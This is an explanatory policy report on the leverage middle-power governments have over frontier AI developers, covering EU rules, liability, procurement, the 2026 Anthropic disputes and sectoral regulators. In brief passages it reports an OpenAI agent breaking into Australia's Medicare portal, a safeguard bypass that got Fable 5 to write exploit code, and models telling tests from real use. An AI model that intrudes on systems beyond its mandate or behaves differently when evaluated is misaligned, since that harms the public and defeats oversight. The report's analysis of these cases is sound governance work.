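# What governments can do early about advanced AI when they have little leverage over its developers

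## Why most governments have limited influence over frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a system that only reads chest X-rays, general-purpose AI can do many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and companies can build it into many products. The frontier moves as more capable models appear, but lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency among frontier developers, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose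 a "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties.

Almost all the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in the United States or China. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX (which now includes the developer xAI), and prominent Chinese ones include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but the estimated computation used to train them is below California's threshold for frontier models. Officials in nearly every other country answer to their citizens for the effects of models whose makers they cannot license, inspect or tax. They lack leverage, which is the ability to change what a developer does through law, money, access or persuasion.

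### How a model reaches a user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process of making an AI system into six stages. Suppose a hospital in a country with no frontier developer uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters from patient records. A local software company sells the assistant, which runs on an American model.

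| Stage | What happens | Who does it in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Workers gather, clean and filter examples from across the internet | The developer, abroad |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | The developer, abroad |
| Post-training | Staff refine the model with worked examples, rewards and penalties, and test it between rounds | The developer, abroad |
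| System integration | Engineers join the model to filters, databases and an interface | The local software company |
| Deployment | People start using the finished product | The hospital |
| Monitoring and updates | Staff track faults and adjust the product or the model | All three |

At the model layer, a developer collects data, pre-trains and post-trains a model, and tests it. This work determines the model's capabilities. A software company or hospital that puts the model to a particular use works at the application layer. One company can work at both layers. For example, OpenAI made the model GPT-5 and also ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

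Now suppose that the assistant invents a drug dose. The health ministry can require a doctor to check every letter, forbid the hospital to use the assistant for prescriptions, and make the software company keep a log of errors. But it cannot make the developer retrain the model, and it cannot find out how often the model invented doses in tests before release. Every other product that uses the model may have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues argue for separate duties at the model layer mainly because each system inherits the capabilities that training established, and nobody can see their full range from a single application.

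How a developer releases a model also affects who controls its use. Under closed release, a hospital using the model sends its requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can change or stop the service. Under open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the hospital can run the model on its own machines. The developer then cannot cut the hospital off, but it also cannot recall a dangerous model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

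### What each kind of government can order

A government that hosts frontier developers can reach their offices and staff through its own courts. It can also restrict exports. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. An executive order that month created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national dependence on foreign AI. China has its own controls and could restrict its companies' future models.

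Even so, a host government's powers are limited. It may be able to review models without being able to block them, and in September 2026 US senators were still negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies can also refuse a host's requests. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while US forces were using its model in operations in Iran. In Segal's view (*The AI Balance of Power*), the dispute leaves open whether companies or the state should govern AI.

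A middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market, a rule-maker or a supplier. It can set conditions for selling or using a model on its territory, and it can punish the hospitals, banks and local firms that break them. It cannot halt a training run abroad or require a licence before a model exists. The European Union has gone furthest in trying to regulate the developers themselves. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office or face fines. South Korea has also imposed legal duties on model providers. These laws depend on foreign companies wanting to sell in the market, so the EU has more influence over them than a small country does.

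California is in a third position, as a state or province inside a host country. Many of the developers are based there, and Senate Bill 53 places duties on them concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". But a state cannot control exports, and Congress can override its laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to do so for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A state can therefore bind developers more directly than most foreign governments can, but only while the national legislature allows it.

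### Companies and computing power abroad

The most obvious reason most governments have little influence over frontier AI is that it is developed in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. All fifty of the top-ranked models also come from these two countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The first estimate covers computing power used for frontier systems, while the second covers AI chips by destination. By either estimate, the rest of the world has less than a fifth.

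Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its estimate does not cover every chip. It also judges that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading frontier developers, although their share is growing. Taiwan is one large exception to the American and Chinese pattern. It has no frontier developer, but every developer needs the chips made there. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

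Could a government get round the problem by raising a frontier developer of its own? The sums involved rule this out for nearly everyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that five companies plan for 2026 and arrives at as much as $828 billion:

- Amazon, $220 billion
- Alphabet, up to $205 billion
- Microsoft, about $170 billion
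- Meta, up to $145 billion
- SpaceX, up to $88 billion

The total covers all capital spending, so it is an upper limit on these firms' spending on AI infrastructure. Still, the total approaches the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year.

The standard cluster for training frontier models in 2026 has 100,000 chips. It costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Older capabilities quickly become cheap, so a determined state can always build a model that matches last year's. Such a model may be good enough for tasks like writing discharge letters, but building it gives the state no say over what the leading developers do next.

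### Knowledge, speed and the fear of losing access

Regulators in most industries depend on the companies they supervise for information, but they can usually hire people who know the trade. In frontier AI, the knowledge is largely inside the developers, who, as Segal points out, understand their models better than regulators do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how little outsiders know about the way developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models. Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Unequal funding widens the gap in knowledge. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI had already passed $109 billion in 2024.

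Even full access to a model would not be enough for a government to assess it reliably. Results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use, a problem experts call the "evaluation gap", and models now distinguish tests from real work more often. A ministry would also need specialists to interpret its findings, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

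Legislation is slow compared with the growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, a roughly sixteenfold rise in three years. Brazil's main AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

Capabilities have advanced just as fast in computer intrusion, a field that worries governments. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on a simulated attack against a company's network. Over eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none had finished it. In July, British and American government evaluators reported that the strongest closed models finished an attack on a simulated corporate network six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski report both results. The evaluators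 had switched off some safeguards, and the tests may differ in difficulty, so the results are better evidence that models are improving than of exactly how fast.

Fixed computation thresholds become outdated for a related reason. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that pace, a developer could in two years match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the new model. Officials who anticipate this face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma," in which early rules may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

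Some governments also hesitate to use the powers they have. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and the June order showed that a host government can end that access within days. Segal adds that companies could also cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. The prospect of investment also discourages governments from using their powers. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus and, in return, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

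*The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private companies already hold the place in world affairs that middle powers are seeking, and notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual output. The comparison is loose, since market value reflects expected profits over many years and output is a single year's production. It also leaves out how quickly Anthropic withdrew its models when its own government stepped in.

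The American developers also depend on other countries. A growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, and four of the five big spenders used more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have good reason to stay in a large market even if its rules are burdensome, but a small country with similar rules probably cannot count on them to stay.

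### Binding law, guidance and direct regulation

Much of what governments have written about AI is not legally binding. Binding law means rules in force that impose legal duties. It excludes guidance and strategies, which state what a government would like, and bills that the legislature has not passed. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found across middle powers are in binding law. The EU's reporting duty for model providers is binding. South Korea's AI guidelines for the financial sector also call for immediate reports of certain incidents, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty for failing to report.

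Direct regulation is narrower than binding law as a whole. It imposes legal duties on those who build or deploy AI, with consequences for breach. A statute that sets up a public laboratory to test models is binding law, but it is not direct regulation if it imposes no duties on developers or on deployers such as hospitals.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks that middle powers have overestimated their influence over the models themselves. He points to repeated delays in implementing the EU's AI Act and says that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also thinks no international agreement will bind the United States, because it treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He wants these governments to focus instead on how people deploy models. This advice is sensible but limited. A health ministry,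 for example, can enforce rules on how a hospital uses a model, but those rules won't fix a fault in the model itself.

An official in that ministry has to work out what a government can do with the leverage it has and in which field it should start. The official also has to decide whether the government should fund foundational research before it turns to direct regulation, or do both at once. Foundational research here means research into how AI systems work, how to measure them and how to make them safe.

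## Listing the levers a government holds and testing their strength

An official who wants something from a frontier developer should start by fixing one specific demand, because a lever that is strong enough for one demand may be useless for another. A small country could probably get a developer to report serious incidents, but it could not make the developer retrain a model. The official then lists every lever the government holds and answers four questions about each:

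1. Whom does it reach? Some levers bind the developer, while others bind only the local software company or the hospital.
2. What legal power backs it? The official should name the statute and the body that can use it. If the power needs a new law, the government does not hold it yet.
3. What would using it cost the government? The bill may include lost services, lost investment and retaliation by the developer's home country.
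4. Can the developer walk away?

A company that faces a rule can comply, at a cost of C. It can ignore the rule, at an expected cost of pF, where F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it. Or it can leave the market and lose the profit V it makes there. If it cares only about money, it will pick the cheapest option, so the rule works only when C is lower than both pF and V.

Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year in a country that fines offenders $20 million and catches one in four violations. Ignoring a rule then costs the developer $5 million on average. If reporting incidents costs $1 million, the developer will report them. If the country demands a separately trained model that costs $60 million, the developer will ignore the rule. Raising the fine to $400 million would lift the expected cost of ignoring the rule to $100 million, but the developer would then leave, because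 no fine can make it meet a demand that costs more than the market is worth. These sums are only a rough guide, since companies also consider their reputation and whether other countries will copy a rule.

### Market access and the EU's rules for models

A government can set conditions on the right to sell. The European Union has the strongest version of this lever. Under its AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

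These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, order a provider to withdraw it from the EU market. Four months is too short to judge how willing the Commission is to use these powers against American companies.

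The duties probably reach beyond Europe when they change the trained model, but may not when they change only how it is released. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper than two. Training costs favour such an effect. No developer is likely to train a second frontier model for Europe, so any weakness it fixes in the model to satisfy the EU is fixed for everyone. But a developer can easily vary the filters, features and release date by region. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it kept its models that handle both images and text out of the EU.

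The Act has probably changed the leading companies' paperwork more than their models so far. Its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, resembles the safety policies that several developers had already written, although the Act's legal duties are harder to drop than a company policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

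Australia's experience in 2026 illustrates why the reporting duty is useful. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. A reporting duty would have set an enforceable deadline and specified where the company should send its report.

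A smaller country can ask developers for documents they already prepare for the EU. Complying then costs them almost nothing, so even a modest market may be enough to persuade them. If the country requires its own format, it raises that cost without learning much more.

### State laws that Congress may override

Congress has so far left California's power over developers in place. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so full pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state laws, still depends on Congress.

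The House and Senate proposals were drafts when they became public in 2026. The Senate version, which Stan describes, would also place a duty of care on AI companies, so states would lose their own rules in return for a stronger national one. California's Senate Bill 53 continues to bind developers until Congress passes such a law.

A state official should therefore treat the lever as temporary and use it first for things that will outlast it. If Congress overrides a state's reporting law, the reports companies have already published will remain public, and foreign governments can also read them for free.

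### Liability

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It needs no inspectors and no advance knowledge of what will go wrong, which suits a government that knows less than the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

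Several contracts may separate the developer from the person harmed. If an AI assistant puts a wrong dose in a discharge letter, the patient sues the hospital, and the hospital sues the local software company. That company's contract with the developer may cap damages at a few months' fees. A legislature that wants the developer to be liable has to limit such caps or let the patient sue the developer directly. Even then, a judgment is worth little if the developer has no assets in the country.

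Liability is weakest when a service disappears. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

### Purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can write conditions into its contracts without passing a law, as Japan does through its purchasing rules. These conditions affect only companies that want the business. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is among the most attractive customers in the world, but it failed to get the terms it wanted from Anthropic.

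The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were written promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the military used the model.

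On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

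The Pentagon issued two designations under two statutes, and so the company had to fight in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts disagreed:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on procurement security |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
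| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The department had enough evidence that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk |

The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into Claude once the military installed it. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but rejected the wider punishment. A week later, a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

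The appeals judges then held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

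For a buyer, the negotiations matter more than the outcome in court. Anthropic walked away and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It regarded the Pentagon's demand as contrary to its founding purpose, and no realistic contract would have been large enough to make it agree. The Pentagon had to start removing a model that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities", and it kept negotiating even after the designation. A health ministry spends far less than the Pentagon, but it usually asks for things that a supplier can provide cheaply, such as error logs or notice before an update.

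### Export controls and the shutdown of June 2026

A host government can stop a developer from serving foreigners at all, a lever that no middle power can match. The United States used it three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

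At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, which required a licence for any foreign user, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

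The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which was that the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. These results deserve some caution because the company was defending itself, but the government published no evidence against them.

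#### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. However, those chips would have physically crossed a border, whereas foreign users of a hosted model receive only its answers.

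Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives no such release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government's best reply is that a user could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the deemed export rule exempts finished programs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release.

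Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises two further objections. First, Commerce issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress is now considering a bill to bring remote access under those controls. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Second, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner.

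Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That argument supports a control on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and that left the legal question open. The government can send another such letter, and the developer that receives it will have to decide within hours whether to obey.

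#### A strong power that was hard to aim

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious flaws and computing power for official research. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional.

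But the government could not target only the people it was worried about. The shutdown also affected American businesses, allied governments and the network defenders who were using Mythos 5. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced access to a Mythos model for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any trusted process for checking a security claim and choosing a proportionate response, and wants a standing review agency to provide one.

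Washington took a more orderly route in November by publishing a rule that extended its chip controls to remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule, which covers advanced chips in data centres in third countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, explains that it closes a loophole that let Chinese companies rent computing power they could not buy. Any country that hosts American chips now has to take account of American rules about who may use them.

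### Voluntary agreements

Developers sign voluntary agreements because the agreements place little burden on them, so an official should read the terms closely. The heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment alongside President Trump on 29 September 2026, at a White House lunch attended by about twenty executives and investors. It encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor.

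The auditor would report to an independent committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this meant each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. This account comes from Görgen, a sharp critic of the deal, who draws on reporting by Politico and Semafor.

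A voluntary agreement can be a stronger lever if it gives a public body something to do. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Britain has no power to block an American model. It got access because it employs people whose findings a developer can use and benefits from being able to cite. The arrangement's weakness is that the company can end it.

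The official should ask who receives information under the agreement, by what date, and what happens if it never arrives. If nothing happens, the government can use purchasing contracts to create a consequence, for example by buying only from companies that have kept their promises.

### Chips, equipment, energy and sites

Some middle powers supply things that developers cannot do without. Developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government can refuse to license exports of those machines. So far it has used that power in line with American policy, by keeping the most advanced ones out of China.

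Judged by the four questions, this lever is powerful but indirect. Refusing to export a machine affects a chipmaker first, then a chip designer, then a cloud company, and finally a developer. Chip factories would keep running on the machines they already have, so the effect might take years to appear. The refusal would also harm every other buyer of advanced chips, and the United States could retaliate. A supplier country gains more from being able to stop exports than from stopping them. The threat suits a demand such as "do not cut us off", where both sides would be making the same kind of threat, but it is poorly suited to getting a developer to test its models better.

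Energy and building sites give a government less leverage, because many countries can offer them. A company can easily go elsewhere before construction begins. Afterwards it can move the chips, but not the buildings or power lines. A government should write its conditions into the planning permit and the power contract at the start. It should choose conditions that the company could not make pointless by using a rival site, such as reserving some of the computing power for public use.

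#### Four futures for a middle power

How much these levers are worth depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
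|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a few develop systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States increasingly restricts access to them. A middle power's best protection may be a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. In Tiered Access, good relations with the host country would be similarly valuable, though slower progress would leave more time to negotiate.

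If a country can get nearly the same capability from an open-weight model as from the best closed ones, a threat to withdraw access loses most of its force. The country also has less control over developers, since there is no company to fine when anyone can download the model. How quickly and safely hospitals, firms and ministries put AI to use then matters most, and they would have little time to adapt if progress were fast.

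Carnegie concludes that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. This is convincing for the Netherlands or Taiwan, which already have such leverage. A country without it would need a long-term industrial policy to build it, and Taiwan's position dates from investments in the early 1980s.

#### Supply-chain leverage or national models

A country without a chokepoint could instead try to build its own AI. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra is a prominent advocate of EuroStack, a campaign for Europe to buy and fund home-grown digital infrastructure. Its appeal is that the US government cannot order a supplier under domestic law to stop service. Leicht argues that middle powers should concentrate on deployment instead.

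Few states can afford to train frontier models, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider a narrower form of national AI realistic, in which a country runs models on its own computers under its own rules. They would combine this with negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a fallback, and capacity shared among neighbours. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can preserve some choice by acting together.

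The open-weight fallback is now quite capable. In July 2026, British and American evaluators tested how well the best closed models could attack a simulated corporate network. They also tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, far less often than the closed models. A hospital could use a model of that standard to write its letters, but a national cyber-defence agency would notice the weaker performance and might hesitate to depend on a Chinese supplier.

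Domestic computing infrastructure keeps ordinary services running when a foreign supplier disappears, while control over a supply-chain chokepoint may preserve access to frontier models. Neither gives a government much say in how developers train and test their models.

### A stocktake for an invented country

Marenia is an invented country outside the EU with 15 million people and no frontier AI developer. A single public health service buys software for every hospital, the country has spare hydroelectric power, and one local factory makes most of the world's supply of a coating used in chip-making machines. Frontier developers earn about $60 million a year in profit there. The health ministry wants them to report, within three days, any serious incident affecting its hospitals.

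| Lever | Whom it reaches | Legal power | Cost to Marenia | Can the developer walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Developers | None yet; needs a statute | Low if it copies the EU's format | Yes, but a report costs far less than the market is worth |
| Purchasing | The software company, and the developer through its contract | Existing procurement law | Some bidders may drop out | Yes, at the price of every hospital in the country |
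| Liability | Hospitals and software companies; developers only if the law limits damage caps | Existing civil law, partly | Slow court cases | Only by leaving |
| Coating exports | Chipmakers, and developers after a long delay | Existing export law | Very high: lost sales and probable retaliation | No, until another factory learns to make it |
| Energy and sites | A company that wants to build | Planning and energy law | Possible loss of the investment | Yes, until construction starts |
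| Controls on exporting models | Nobody | None, as no frontier model is made there | None | Not applicable |
| Voluntary agreement | Whoever signs | None | Staff time | Yes, at any moment |

For this demand, the ministry should begin with purchasing, because it already has that power and can require the software company to obtain the same promise from the developer. The contract should name the office that receives reports, so that nobody has to send them to a public mailbox. A later statute, modelled on the EU's duty, can extend the requirement to private clinics, with existing regulators such as the medicines agency enforcing it in their own fields. Threatening the coating trade would be far out of proportion to a demand for incident reports.

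Suppose the ministry asks for 90 days' notice before a developer withdraws a model from the hospitals. A contract can guarantee this notice against an ordinary business decision, but not against the developer's home government, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The coating factory might give the US government a reason to spare Marenia, but only if Marenian diplomats have raised the subject before a crisis, and even then the ministry could not count on it. Keeping an open-weight model on the health service's own machines and practising the switch to it would be more reliable.

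Finally, the ministry wants to test new models before their release, but Marenia has no lever strong enough to make developers allow this. It could still offer something a developer lacks, such as doctors who can check a model's medical answers in Marenian. A developer that found their work useful might give them access before release.

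## Working through regulators that already have authority

Marenia's health ministry could demand incident reports without a new law because it already bought the hospitals' software. Many regulators are in a similar position. A sectoral regulator, which supervises one field such as health, transport or finance, already knows which firms work there, can question and punish them, and has a legal duty to prevent certain harms.

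Such a regulator can start by identifying AI as a new way to cause a harm it already polices, such as fraud or the unfair refusal of credit. It can then issue guidance on how firms should control the risk, and its staff can ask about AI at their regular meetings and inspections. If a firm ignores the guidance and customers suffer, the regulator can punish it under existing law for the fraud or the unfair refusal.

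### Financial supervision in the UAE, South Korea and Israel

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) issued guidance of this kind in February 2026. CBUAE (2026) presented it as consumer protection and applied it to every financial institution it licenses. The guidance is not legally binding, but the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) tells banks to expect questions about it from their supervisors. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said the guidance works like binding law, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

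The UAE's central bank is strictest about "high-impact decisions", such as whether to approve a loan or pay an insurance claim. Customers must be able to ask a person to review these decisions. Banks should test their systems for bias at least once a year and after any major change to a model. They may let AI work without human involvement only in "low-risk, non-material processes" (quoted in Out-Law's *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*).

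The guidance also affects AI suppliers. A bank remains responsible for a model it buys, so it should obtain the right to audit the supplier and keep the ability to suspend the system. Hadef & Partners think many institutions may have to renegotiate their AI and cloud contracts. A frontier developer could easily refuse one small bank, but it would have more to lose by refusing if every licensed bank in the country needed the same clause. An audit clause would still only give the bank information about the model, with no power to change it.

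South Korea's guidelines are gentler, and firms apply them at their own discretion. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026) sets out seven principles that took effect on 22 June. One is that AI should only assist people for now, with a human supervisor responsible for the final decision. Two other public bodies supply a risk framework and a security guidebook to help firms apply the principles. *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* (Libatique, 2026) reports that the Commission is considering binding rules.

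In May the Commission also met the security chiefs of large financial companies to discuss the threat from Anthropic's frontier model Mythos (Financial Services Commission, *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). It planned to relax its rules on isolating internal networks so that firms could defend themselves with AI. In July it issued guidelines on threats from frontier models and approved immunity for firms whose systems go down during AI security tests or while they install security fixes (MLex, *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats*, 2026). Although the Commission could not make Mythos less capable, it could remove a penalty that might have discouraged firms from fixing their software.

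Israel's anti-money-laundering authority adapted its existing reporting system to cover AI-enabled fraud. The system dates from 2002 and receives tens of thousands of reports of unusual activity each year, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Israel Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority* (2023). In September 2025 the authority published warning signs of fraud that uses generative AI or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and told firms to report suspected cases. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande calls this a new regulatory requirement, although Schwab and colleagues class the document as guidance. Firms still report through the same system, and the authority can now pick out the cases that involve AI.

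A year earlier, the US financial-crime agency FinCEN had taken a similar approach, sending banks a list of warning signs for deepfake fraud (FinCEN, 2024).

### Japan's purchasing guideline

Japan uses its purchasing power similarly. It revised its guideline on buying and using generative AI in June 2026 (Digital Agency, 2026), and the new version took effect on 1 September.

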